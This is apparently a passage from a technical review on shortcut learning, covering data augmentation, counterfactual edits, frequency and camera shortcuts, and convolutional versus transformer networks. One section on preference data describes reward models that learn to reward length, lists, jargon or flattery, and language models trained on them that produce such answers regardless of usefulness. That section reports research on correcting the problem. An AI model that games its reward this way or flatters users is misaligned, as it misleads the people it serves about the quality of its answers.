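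Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2025), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for Improving Model Robustness*, added objects at random because removing them is difficult. In a sample of skin photographs, dark frames around the edge appeared in 26% of malignant cases and 5% of benign ones. Rulers were more evenly distributed, at 29% and 21%. The researchers trained three types of network, then inserted frames or rulers into the test photographs and counted the predictions that changed. They used separate sets of frames for training and testing.

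The table compares ordinary training with training in which the object was added to each photograph with 50% probability. The F1 scores are for unaltered test photographs.

| Network and inserted object | Predictions changed, ordinary training | Predictions changed, augmentation | F1, ordinary training | F1, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, frame | 25.6% | 0.7% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| EfficientNet, frame | 6.7% | 4.1% | 86.6% | 79.1% |
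| Vision transformer, frame | 66.6% | 2.1% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| DenseNet, ruler | 1.9% | 1.2% | 89.6% | 88.9% |
| EfficientNet, ruler | 2.3% | 2.1% | 87.9% | 89.0% |
| Vision transformer, ruler | 2.5% | 0.5% | 88.9% | 80.3% |

The two largest effects, for frames in DenseNet and the vision transformer, are hard to dismiss. With ordinary training, almost every prediction that changed went from benign to malignant, as the correlation in the data would suggest. Augmentation nearly eliminated these changes without lowering F1. The other results are less clear. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues describe the increase in errors as negligible, but two of the six comparisons show a loss of more than seven points.

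Their tables give one figure for each setting and no spread between runs, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences are real. For EfficientNet, adding a frame changed 2.5%, 4.1%, 5.5% and 2.7% of predictions when the chance of receiving a frame in training was 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, respectively. That pattern has no obvious cause, and variation between runs could explain it. The vision transformer's loss of F1 is more consistent, with scores between 78.8% and 80.3% at all four levels of ruler augmentation. But all four scores are compared with the same baseline of 88.9%, so an unusually good baseline run would have made every loss look larger.

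Automatic editing can fail more often in some groups than in others. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes making four new backgrounds for every Waterbirds training picture and discarding any picture in which software could not find the bird. Three of the four groups grew to exactly five times their original size, but the fourth, waterbirds on water, fell 195 pictures short. That shortfall is under 4% of the group and probably harmless, but a higher failure rate could introduce a new imbalance. A person or a second model can also accept or reject each edit, as in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025).

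### Rewriting text

The rewritten film reviews discussed earlier come from a 2020 study by Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton. They found that classifiers trained on the original reviews did badly on the rewritten ones, and vice versa. Classifiers trained on both sets did well on both. This was good evidence that the classifiers had relied on words such as "horror", but weaker evidence that the method would help elsewhere, because the same editing process had produced the rewritten training and test reviews.

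Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested this in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, using the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They compared edited data with a similar amount of ordinary data, the same kind of control that Tanaka and colleagues used for their landscapes. The edited data did not improve performance on other datasets and sometimes made the models less robust.

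Joshi and He found that narrow edits can backfire, which may explain this. People asked to reverse a label tend to make a few familiar changes, such as adding a negation. Stretching a landscape avoids the problem because it changes the shortcut without changing any core features.

### Editing preference data for reward models

More recent work applies the idea to reward models, which score answers. Developers train them on pairs of answers where people have marked the one they prefer, then use the scores to train language models. If people more often choose the longer answer, or the one with a list, the reward model can learn to score length or lists instead of quality. A language model trained on those scores may produce long answers or lists whether or not they help.

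Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness. In a sample of training data for popular reward models, when only one of two answers had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. For each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the results to undo the exaggeration. They compared these two rewritten versions. Both carry traces of rewriting, so those traces are less likely to affect the comparison.

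Three people judged each pair, and the models disagreed with the majority 39.4% of the time. Further training on added pairs that labeled the exaggerated answer as worse reduced the disagreement to 32.5%. The average difference between how often models and people chose the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Overall accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, stayed about the same.

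The two improvements differ in size because a model can choose the longer answer as often as people do and still choose it in the wrong cases. Augmentation halved the difference in overall rates but cut disagreements by only about a sixth, which suggests that much of this mismatch remained. Results for individual features are also imprecise. With 100 pairs, a disagreement rate near 39% has a standard error of about five points from the choice of questions alone.

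Marking every exaggerated answer as worse could also create the opposite shortcut, a preference for short and plain answers. Length is sometimes a core feature, since some questions need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Bu and colleagues (2025) that balanced the training pairs by length. Balancing weakened the link between length and score, but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Separating length from quality inside the model had the same drawbacks. The paper also argues that correcting one bias at a time can cause training to strengthen others, so a model that no longer rewards length might reward formatting or flattery more.

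An alternative is to augment with both edits that improve an answer and edits that only change its style. According to *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), Crome, the method from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, uses edited answers to teach a reward model to distinguish the two kinds of edit. This should work better for length than a blanket penalty, because a longer answer can still score higher when the extra material is useful.

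## Does ordinary augmentation help when the shortcut is unknown?

Repainting backgrounds or inserting rulers only works if someone has already identified the background or the ruler as a possible shortcut. Ordinary augmentation doesn't require that knowledge, but developers use it mainly to raise accuracy on new pictures from the same source. Any effect on a shortcut is a by-product and depends on which features the augmentation disturbs.

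### What the common alterations change

| Alteration | Mainly disturbs | Mostly leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Random crop, enlarged to full size | Overall shape, size, position | Texture, colour, most of the background |
| Horizontal flip | Left-right direction, such as lettering | Nearly everything else |
| Colour change | Hue, brightness, contrast | Shape, pattern of the texture |
| Blur | Fine texture, traces of the camera | Overall shape, colour, layout |
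| MixUp: blends two pictures and their labels | Clarity of all features | The link between each feature and the label |
| CutMix: pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes the labels by area | Overall shape, layout | Texture, colour and background within each piece |

None of these breaks the link between bird and background in Waterbirds. If a MixUp picture is 70% gull at sea and 30% sparrow among bamboo, its label is 70% waterbird, so the amount of sea predicts the label as well as the amount of gull does.

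Augmentation can weaken a shortcut by making it harder to learn, even if the shortcut still predicts the label. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) describes an experiment on small pictures of cats and dogs in which the position of an artificial mark indicated the class. In two versions of the experiment, random shifts moved the mark but kept the cats' marks apart from the dogs', so its position still predicted the label. Test accuracy could still improve. Random crops sometimes helped more than moving the mark alone, perhaps because they also shifted useful features.

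### Crops, colours and texture

The standard recipe for training on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, includes random crops that can keep as little as 8% of a picture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, suspected that such crops cut off parts of an object's outline and so make shape less reliable than texture. They compared random crops with central ones, using the mixed shape-and-texture images described earlier. All four of their networks had a higher shape bias with central crops. For ResNet-50, it was 28.4%, against 19.5% with random crops. But random crops gave higher accuracy on ordinary photographs, 76.6% against 70.7%, which is why people use them.

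Changing a picture's appearance had the opposite effect. With random crops still in place, colour distortion alone raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 25.8%, blur alone to 25.2% and noise alone to 30.7%. Rotation by right angles made no difference (19.4%), and Cutout, which erases a patch of the picture, made little (21.4%). The table shows the results as the researchers combined the useful changes.

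| Training, each row adding to the last | Shape bias | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, hand-drawn sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| More frequent alterations | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

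The share of images that the network classified by their correct shape rose from 11.7% to 38.3%, so the rise in shape bias is not just an artefact of the ratio. However, most of the gain on sketches came from colour distortion alone. The last two steps added 13.5 points of shape bias but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.4 points and did not help on sketches. Texture is often a core feature in photographs, such as the fur of a dog breed, so a network that uses it less may be worse at the task. The table also gives only one figure per recipe, and a later ten-run study of augmentation against texture bias found no significant gain.

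### A shortcut that augmentation strengthened

Higher accuracy can come with heavier reliance on a shortcut. In *ModelDiff*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 networks to recognise 17 kinds of animal. Average accuracy was 81% without augmentation and 89% with random crops and flips.

To find out what else had changed, the researchers estimated how much each training picture influenced the prediction for each test picture. To do this, they trained networks on many random subsets of the data and related each prediction to the pictures in the subset. Then they looked for groups of test pictures where the two kinds of network depended on different training pictures. One group showed spiders on webs, and another showed salamanders with yellow spots.

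The method only suggests a difference, so the researchers tested it directly by adding a spider web to random pictures. The web raised confidence in the label "spider" by 15% on average in networks trained with augmentation, and by 1% in the others. A likely reason is that a tight crop of a spider photograph may leave only the web to learn the label from. The effect is averaged over training runs as well as pictures, so one unusual seed is unlikely to explain it.

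### Shortcuts that people cannot easily see

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns called frequencies. Broad waves carry large areas of light and dark, and narrow waves carry fine detail such as a zebra's stripes. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, looked for classes that a network could recognise from only a few frequencies. For ten ImageNet classes, they removed one frequency at a time and measured how much the loss rose. They then kept the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for each class and deleted the rest from the test pictures.

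The first figure in each table cell is the share of the class's filtered pictures that the network still recognised. The second is the share of other pictures, filtered the same way, that it wrongly put in that class. When both are high, the network is using those frequencies to identify the class. AutoAugment applies a selection of common alterations, AugMix blends several altered versions of the same picture, and stylised training replaces the original textures with artistic ones.

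| Network | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80%, 12% | 54%, 19% | 80%, 4% |
| ResNet-18, AutoAugment | 26%, 1% | 18%, 6% | 22%, 1% |
| ResNet-18, AugMix | 16%, 1% | 88%, 24% | 34%, 3% |
| ResNet-18, stylised training | 6%, 0% | 6%, 6% | 98%, 55% |
| ResNet-50 | 16%, 5% | 70%, 23% | 42%, 4% |

AugMix weakened the zebra shortcut and strengthened the one for container ships. Stylised training nearly eliminated both but created a strong one for Siamese cats. The larger ResNet-50 relied less on the zebra frequencies but had the container-ship shortcut and a new one for airliners. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither augmentation nor greater capacity fully prevents frequency shortcuts.

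Some of the low figures in the table may reflect shortcuts that the search missed rather than real improvements. A follow-up, *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025), tested groups of frequencies together instead of one by one. The new method found strong shortcuts in six of the same ten classes, while the old one had found them in two. For airliners, the recognition rate from the selected frequencies was 88% with the new method and 8% with the old. The high figures for AugMix and stylised training are harder to explain by missed shortcuts.

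The new method was also fast enough to test all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and it found frequency shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers. In the most extreme case, ResNet-18 recognised 66% of window screen pictures when they were complete and 94% when they were reduced to a few frequencies. Classes with shortcuts scored better than other classes on new photographs and on blurred or noisy ones, where most of the texture survives, but worse on paintings, cartoons and toys.

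Cameras and image files leave subtler traces. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Invisible Shortcuts* that photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and that file compression also varies with the subject. In ImageNet, compression settings are only weakly associated with class (0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1). When the researchers recompressed the training pictures to strengthen this association, networks relied on the traces more consistently, and accuracy on the original test pictures fell once the association was strong.

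They then trained ResNet-50 on unmodified ImageNet using different augmentations. Blur noticeably reduced sensitivity to compression and other processing but had little effect on sensitivity to the camera. Blur, colour changes and greyscale conversion together greatly reduced both. Accuracy rose from 44.2% to 45.0% on corrupted pictures, from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic renditions, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches.

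It is unclear how much of that gain came from removing camera traces. In Hermann, Chen and Kornblith's experiment, colour distortion alone raised accuracy on sketches by 5.7 points, and sketches differ from photographs in many ways besides camera traces. Sensitivity to these traces can also be useful, since the networks with the strongest compression shortcut were better at detecting AI-generated pictures.

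### Mixing examples of text

Text has no close equivalent of blurring or cropping, but a network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and these lists can be mixed. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, compared ordinary mixup, which combines random pairs of examples and their labels, with their own method, InterpoLL. InterpoLL first trains a small model and treats the examples that model gets wrong as exceptions to the shortcut. It then combines each typical example with an exception that has the same label, with the exception making up at most 50% of the mixture.

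One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, the answer is usually "yes" for pairs that share many words, and the HANS test set contains pairs for which that rule fails. Another task was to identify toxic comments, with accuracy measured on minority groups of examples. The figures are averages over five runs, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

| Training | Ordinary sentence pairs | HANS | Toxic comments, minority groups |
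|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9 ± 0.3% | 62.4 ± 1.3% | 63.5 ± 0.9% |
| Mixup | 84.7 ± 0.3% | 69.3 ± 1.4% | 66.9 ± 1.1% |
| LISA, which needs group labels | 84.5 ± 0.5% | 72.2 ± 0.8% | 70.7 ± 0.4% |
| InterpoLL | 84.6 ± 0.5% | 75.6 ± 0.7% | 73.9 ± 0.3% |

Even plain mixup raised the HANS score by nearly seven points, about five times the standard deviation between runs. But it barely changed the score on a collection of texts from other domains (69.4%, against 69.3% for ordinary training) and slightly lowered the score on product reviews, while InterpoLL improved both.

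InterpoLL is only partly a method for unknown shortcuts, because although nobody has to name the shortcut, the method assumes that the small model's errors reveal where the shortcut fails. When Korakakis and colleagues reversed the mixing, adding typical examples to the exceptions, accuracy on the exceptions fell. They also measured how easily a second model could detect word overlap in the network's internal representation. The score was 2.7 after InterpoLL and 2.9 after ordinary training, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for each. The network still encoded word overlap, so the gain on HANS probably came from a change in how the network used that information.

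### Two shortcuts at once

The container ship and Siamese cat examples suggest that an improvement in one place can move the problem elsewhere. A network uses whatever predicts the label to reduce its loss, so if an alteration makes one cue harder to use, the network may rely on another instead. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two known shortcuts, to study this.

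Each picture has a car in the centre, a scene behind it and another object on the right. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. In training, the background matches the car 95% of the time, with alleys for city cars and forest roads for country cars. The object, such as a fireplug or a cow, also matches the car 95% of the time, independently of the background. Both cues match in 90.25% of training pictures, and neither matches in only 0.25%. The test set contains every combination equally often.

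The table's last column gives accuracy weighted to match the training data. The other columns show how many percentage points accuracy drops below that figure when one or both cues are misleading.

| Training | Drop, background misleads | Drop, object misleads | Drop, both mislead | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 | 97.6% |
| MixUp | 12.6 | 9.3 | 61.8 | 98.3% |
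| CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 | 96.6% |
| Cutout | 15.8 | 10.4 | 71.4 | 97.8% |
| AugMix | 10.3 | 12.1 | 70.2 | 98.2% |
| CF+F, a targeted augmentation | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 | 96.8% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 96.7% |

CutMix more than halved the accuracy drop from misleading objects but nearly tripled the drop from misleading backgrounds. When both were misleading, accuracy with CutMix was about 10%, far worse than guessing. One possible reason is that CutMix bases the label on the pasted rectangle's area, even though the rectangle often contains more background than car.

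Li and colleagues also count Cutout, AugMix and CF+F as strengthening a shortcut, but those increases are all below one point, and the table doesn't show how much results varied between runs. Only the CutMix result is clearly large. MixUp reduced all three drops slightly.

Methods that use labels for one shortcut had the same problem to a greater degree, increasing reliance on the shortcut that wasn't labeled. GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced with Waterbirds, concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. With labels for the background only, it cut the background drop from 14.6 to 4.2 points but raised the object drop from 11.3 to 26.9. With labels for the object only, it cut the object drop from 11.0 to 0.5 but raised the background drop from 15.4 to 31.4. With both sets of labels, it reduced both drops.

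Guessing the labels didn't solve the problem. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, then trains again with more weight on the examples it got wrong. With one pass through the data in the first stage, the final drops were 8.1 points for backgrounds and 13.3 for objects. With two passes, they were 23.3 and 5.3. Networks learn the background first, so one extra pass changed which shortcut the first stage exposed.

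For natural photographs, the researchers used a shortcut they had discovered in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. Their test set, ImageNet-W, adds a similar watermark to every ordinary test picture. The watermark lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% and raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. A range of models, including very large ones, lost an average of 10.7 points.

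Ordinary augmentation reduced this loss for ResNet-50, to 18.6 points with MixUp, 16.8 with AugMix and 14.8 with CutMix. In a second experiment, where the researchers retrained only the last layer of a network, every ordinary augmentation appeared to strengthen at least one shortcut. That evidence is thin, because for CutMix and Cutout the watermark's boost to carton accuracy rose only from 30 points to 32. ImageNet has 50 test pictures per class, so this is a difference of one picture.

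Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, which uses one targeted augmentation for each known shortcut. The network shares its earlier layers but has a separate last layer for each augmentation and one for unaltered pictures. A small classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new picture most resembles and weights the last layers' predictions accordingly. On ImageNet, this cut the watermark loss from 25.4 to 6.2 points and also reduced reliance on texture and background, with almost no loss of accuracy. A single last layer trained on all the augmentations together cut the watermark loss almost as much, to 6.7 points, but helped less with background and with one of the two texture tests. The method requires a list of the shortcuts, so it can't help with one that nobody has noticed.

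Stojnić and colleagues report the opposite pattern for camera traces. Training a small extra layer to hide compression settings also made networks less sensitive to resizing and to the camera used. The two findings are compatible because compression, resizing and camera noise all leave traces in fine detail, where one change can remove several at once, while a background and a cow have much less in common.

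### Why removing one shortcut can hurt some groups

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, the researchers left the theory to future work, and Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, supplies some. The model is linear, and each feature that agrees with the label with probability $\rho$ contributes evidence of strength

$$s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

The classifier adds the strengths of the features that point to the right answer and subtracts the strengths of those that point to the wrong one. It is correct if the total is positive. Augmentation that fully randomises a shortcut removes it from the total.

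Suppose the car indicates the right label 90% of the time (a strength of 2.20), the background 95% (2.94) and the object 85% (1.73). The table shows the total strengths for pictures in which the car indicates the right label.

| Cues that mislead | No augmentation | Object randomised | Background randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.88 | 5.14 | 3.93 |
| Background only | 0.99 | −0.75 | 3.93 |
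| Object only | 3.41 | 5.14 | 0.46 |
| Both | −2.48 | −0.75 | 0.46 |

Randomising the object makes the classifier fail when only the background is misleading, because the object no longer helps the car outweigh the background. The weight on the background has not changed, so a larger drop in accuracy need not mean greater reliance on that shortcut. Randomising the background instead makes the classifier correct on every group, even though the object is still a shortcut, because the car is now the strongest cue.

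Alavi proves that in this model, randomising more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can harm other groups. The UrbanCars results for methods with labels fit this pattern. With either set of labels, all four methods Li and colleagues tried did better than ordinary training when both cues were misleading, even though the drop for the unlabelled cue grew. CutMix did worse, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because it doesn't randomise a shortcut while leaving the rest of the picture unchanged.

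The paper also considers mistakes in automatic editing. A validator, usually another model, checks that each edit has preserved the right answer, but it sometimes accepts an edit that has changed it. If the core feature is right with probability $p$ and the remaining shortcuts have total strength $R$, every group stays correct only while the share of bad edits is below

$$\delta^* = \frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1}, \qquad \sigma(R)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-R}}.$$

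In the example, the limit is about 6% with only the background randomised and 50% with both shortcuts randomised. The limit is much lower when the data are noise-free and the network fits every example. In one simulation, one bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Penalising large weights restored some tolerance for bad edits.

The theory assumes that augmentation alters every training image. When Alavi altered half of them, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. In further experiments, deep networks showed similar signs of the Whac-A-Mole effect, along with the predicted rise in worst-group accuracy.

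Alavi's practical method, PEEL, proposes edits, keeps those that change the network's output more than irrelevant edits do, has a person check a sample, then retrains the network and repeats. One version gets its proposals from the network's mistakes, so nobody has to name the shortcut first. When it could choose from a library of exact edits, it beat methods that use group labels on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. When it had to generate the edits itself, it improved on ordinary training in five of six benchmarks but did less well than with exact edits. The second result is the better guide to unknown shortcuts, because the library already contained the right edits.

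### Harm to particular classes

Augmentation can also raise average accuracy while lowering it for certain classes. Randall Balestriero, Léon Bottou and Yann LeCun showed this on ImageNet in 2022 with crops and colour changes, training 20 networks for each strength of crop. This happens because the same alteration may leave the label correct for one class but not for another.

*A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (Angelakis and Rass, 2024) repeated the test on three sets of smaller pictures, with four runs per setting. It combined flips with random crops that removed a growing share of each picture's height and width. On CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle pictures, ResNet-50's average accuracy peaked at 76.4% when the crops removed 10% and fell to about 21% when they removed 70%.

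Individual classes differed far more than the average suggests. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% when the crops removed 36%. Accuracy on coats started to fall from 86% when they removed only 10%, and was near zero at 43%. Four runs are enough to establish a drop that large, but not to pinpoint the best setting for each class. EfficientNet, another convolutional network, behaved much like ResNet-50, while a vision transformer was more robust or followed a different pattern.

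These losses may not be due to shortcuts. A close crop of a coat may look just like a shirt, in which case the augmentation has damaged the core feature. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the finding to methods that mix images. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures the damage as the change in the gap between the best and worst classes, and proposes a training method that reduces it on five datasets.

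### When ordinary augmentation is likely to help

Training data alone is not enough to identify the shortcut because, as Alavi notes, two different causal explanations can produce exactly the same data but imply that different features will remain reliable. Choosing an augmentation therefore means guessing which features don't matter. Guessing that colour doesn't matter is reasonable for telling ships from aircraft, but not for telling apart birds that differ mainly in plumage.

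Ordinary augmentation is most likely to help when the shortcut lies in colour or fine detail and the core feature doesn't, as with camera traces. It also helps if the alterations resemble the conditions the model will be used in. In *DFM-X*, Wang, Brune and colleagues (2023) designed an augmentation to counter frequency shortcuts. It raised ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted pictures from 77.5% to at most 81.4%. AugMix, which doesn't target any shortcut, reached 83.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the similarity between AugMix's alterations and the corruptions in the test. Combining the two methods gave up to 84.6%.

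Ordinary augmentation is much less likely to help with backgrounds, accompanying objects and other large cues, because they survive most crops, flips and colour changes. Gao and colleagues' proof about alterations unrelated to the background is consistent with this. The most useful thing a developer can do about such shortcuts is look for them, for example by adding a suspected cue to test pictures, as Shah and colleagues did with the spider web.

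## Does the choice of architecture change reliance on shortcuts?

A network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections, affects which features it can extract easily, so two networks can learn different features from the same data. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 slide small filters across a picture, so their early layers respond to local patterns. Vision transformers cut the picture into squares, often 16 pixels wide, and use a mechanism called attention to combine information from all of them. Attention might help a network focus on a bird in the picture, but it might also make it easier for the network to use the whole scene.

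Architecture can also prevent a model from using a shortcut. Tanaka and colleagues' rank-only models could not rely on heights because they never received them. Equivariant networks have a similar restriction built into their layers, which process a rotated picture in the same way as the original.

Greater capacity, roughly a larger number of adjustable weights, could either reduce or increase reliance on shortcuts. A large network can learn subtle core features that a small one misses. But it can also memorise the exceptions to a shortcut, as described earlier, or learn a shortcut too complicated for a small network.

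### Convolutional networks and transformers

Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, made an early comparison of transformers and convolutional networks on Waterbirds. They took networks pretrained on either the standard ImageNet or ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many pictures, and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on Waterbirds. To measure reliance on the background directly, they pasted each bird onto both water and land and checked whether correct predictions changed. The first three networks in the table are transformers and the others are convolutional.

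| Network | Weights (millions) | Worst-group accuracy, ImageNet | Worst-group accuracy, ImageNet-21k | Flip rate, ImageNet | Flip rate, ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base transformer | 86 | 44.6% | 89.3% | 28.1% | 6.1% |
| Small transformer | 22 | 46.7% | 85.5% | 25.7% | 6.7% |
| Tiny transformer | 6 | 41.8% | 71.7% | 28.9% | 22.4% |
| BiT, 50 layers, wide | 211 | 60.3% | 80.5% | 22.2% | 7.1% |
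| BiT, 101 layers | 43 | 64.9% | 77.5% | 19.2% | 7.8% |
| BiT, 50 layers | 24 | 63.5% | 75.1% | 21.3% | 11.1% |

The best transformer beat the best convolutional network by about nine points with the larger pretraining set, but every convolutional network beat every transformer by more than 13 points with the smaller one. Changing the pretraining shifted the base transformer's score by 45 points, far more than either gap between the two architectures.

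The flip rates of the best networks were only one point apart, partly because the flip rate averages over all birds, and fewer than a quarter of them are waterbirds, which usually make up the worst group. The test pairs also included birds from the training set, whose labels the networks had already learned.

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the transformers' success partly to attention across the whole image. When they let each image patch attend only to nearby patches, worst-group accuracy fell steadily. However, they imposed this restriction only at test time, so accuracy may have fallen simply because the network lost connections it had learned to use during training.

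A later comparison, *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (Zhang, Pang and Mauw, 2025), controlled for more of the differences between networks. It used eight networks pretrained on the standard ImageNet, each with 20 to 30 million weights, searched the same range of training settings for each, and averaged 16 runs. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Convolutional network | Accuracy | Transformer | Accuracy |
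|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | Hiera-T | 43.6% |
| BiT-S | 42.4% | ViT-S | 43.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 47.7% | DeiT3-S | 51.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-T | 51.9% | Swin-T | 52.1% |

The best networks of each type differed by 0.2 points, well within the stated uncertainty of about 1.3 points for each. Differences within a type were much larger. Even ViT-S and DeiT3-S, which have the same architecture, differed by eight points, so that gap must come from how their developers pretrained them. All these accuracies are low partly because each run used a random half of the training data, with only 28 waterbirds on land.

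Zhang and colleagues also tested four of the networks on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour and sex are correlated. The best convolutional network scored 44.8% and the best transformer 44.6%. Neither type avoids shortcuts in general. Both learned the frequency shortcuts described earlier, and the ImageNet watermark lowered accuracy across a range of models.

### Where each type encodes the shortcut

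The ranking of architectures can also change with the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, trained three convolutional networks and two transformers five times each. On Waterbirds, the transformers' worst-group accuracies were 65% and 66%, between those of ResNet-50 (63%) and ResNeXt (70%). On photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appeared beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones, the transformers scored 16% and 12%, below all three convolutional networks (22% to 42%). The standard deviation between runs was at most two points, so the change in ranking is unlikely to be due to the random seeds.

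The same researchers looked for individual units that responded to the shortcut. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier, they found the part of the picture that affected it most and scored the unit by how much of that part lay on the patch. In ResNet-18, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Switching off the units that scored above 0.7 raised worst-group accuracy from 37% to 40%.

The base transformer had no such distinct set of units. Its average score was 0.23, compared with 0.40 for ResNet-18, yet its worst-group accuracy was less than half of ResNet-18's. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a network ignores the shortcut. The transformer's units responded to wide areas of the picture, which lowers the score whatever the network relies on.

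Pruning a shortcut out of a network can also remove useful information. Le and colleagues pruned ResNet-18 to remove the connections that encoded patches. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to about 49%, roughly the same as the pruned network's accuracy on those with a patch.

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained some layers of each network on pictures with a shortcut and the others on matching data without it, then measured the effect on errors. Early and middle layers mostly encoded the shortcut, while the last layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the loss of core features. When the shortcut was a watermark, the transformer had done about 80% of the encoding by the end of the third of its six blocks of layers, compared with 19% to 39% for the convolutional networks.

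They also measured how much a shortcut raised each network's error on data where the shortcut no longer predicted the label. The shortcut agreed with the label in over 99% of training pictures. The figures are in percentage points, calculated from averages over five runs.

| Network | Watermark | Background (Waterbirds) | Sex and hair colour (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, convolutional | 45.2 | 22.8 | 15.3 |
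| ResNet-18, convolutional | 21.0 | 16.1 | 13.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional | 9.7 | 10.1 | 15.0 |
| DeiT-Ti, transformer | 14.1 | 17.9 | 14.6 |

The choice of network made a large difference for the watermark but little for the faces. The transformer fell between the best and worst convolutional networks in every column, so whether a network is a transformer or convolutional explains little of the variation.

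### The role of pretraining

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) distinguished the features a network has learned from those it uses to make predictions. They froze every layer except the last and retrained that one on data with equal numbers of examples from each group. If worst-group accuracy then rises, the earlier layers already contained useful information about the core feature.

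On Waterbirds, ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with GroupDRO, which concentrates on the worst group. Retraining the last layer changed these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%. Ordinary training had taught the network to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

They then compared 78 models on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA, and 40 each on satellite images and chest X-rays, and found no qualitative difference between convolutional networks and transformers. A large ConvNeXt, which is convolutional, reached 88.9% on Waterbirds without the retraining step, almost the same as Ghosal and colleagues' best transformer. On every dataset except the X-rays, worst-group accuracy after retraining rose almost linearly with average accuracy.

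Before retraining, average accuracy and worst-group accuracy were less closely related. On Waterbirds, many models had a worst-group accuracy of around 20% regardless of their average accuracy. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 had the highest worst-group accuracy, 51%, although its average accuracy was lower than that of a very large ConvNeXt. Average accuracy is therefore a better guide to how well a network represents the core feature than to how much it relies on the shortcut.

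Pretraining mattered even with the architecture fixed. The next table shows worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50 after retraining the last layer. The three methods in the "without labels" column use ImageNet images but not their labels.

| Dataset | No pretraining | Pretraining with labels | Pretraining without labels, three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56% | 94% | 85% to 89% |
| CelebA | 86% | 88% | 87% to 89% |
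| Satellite images | 28% | 44% | 40% to 45% |

Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, had less effect. Models trained without augmentation or a penalty on large weights still learned competitive features, especially on Waterbirds and CelebA.

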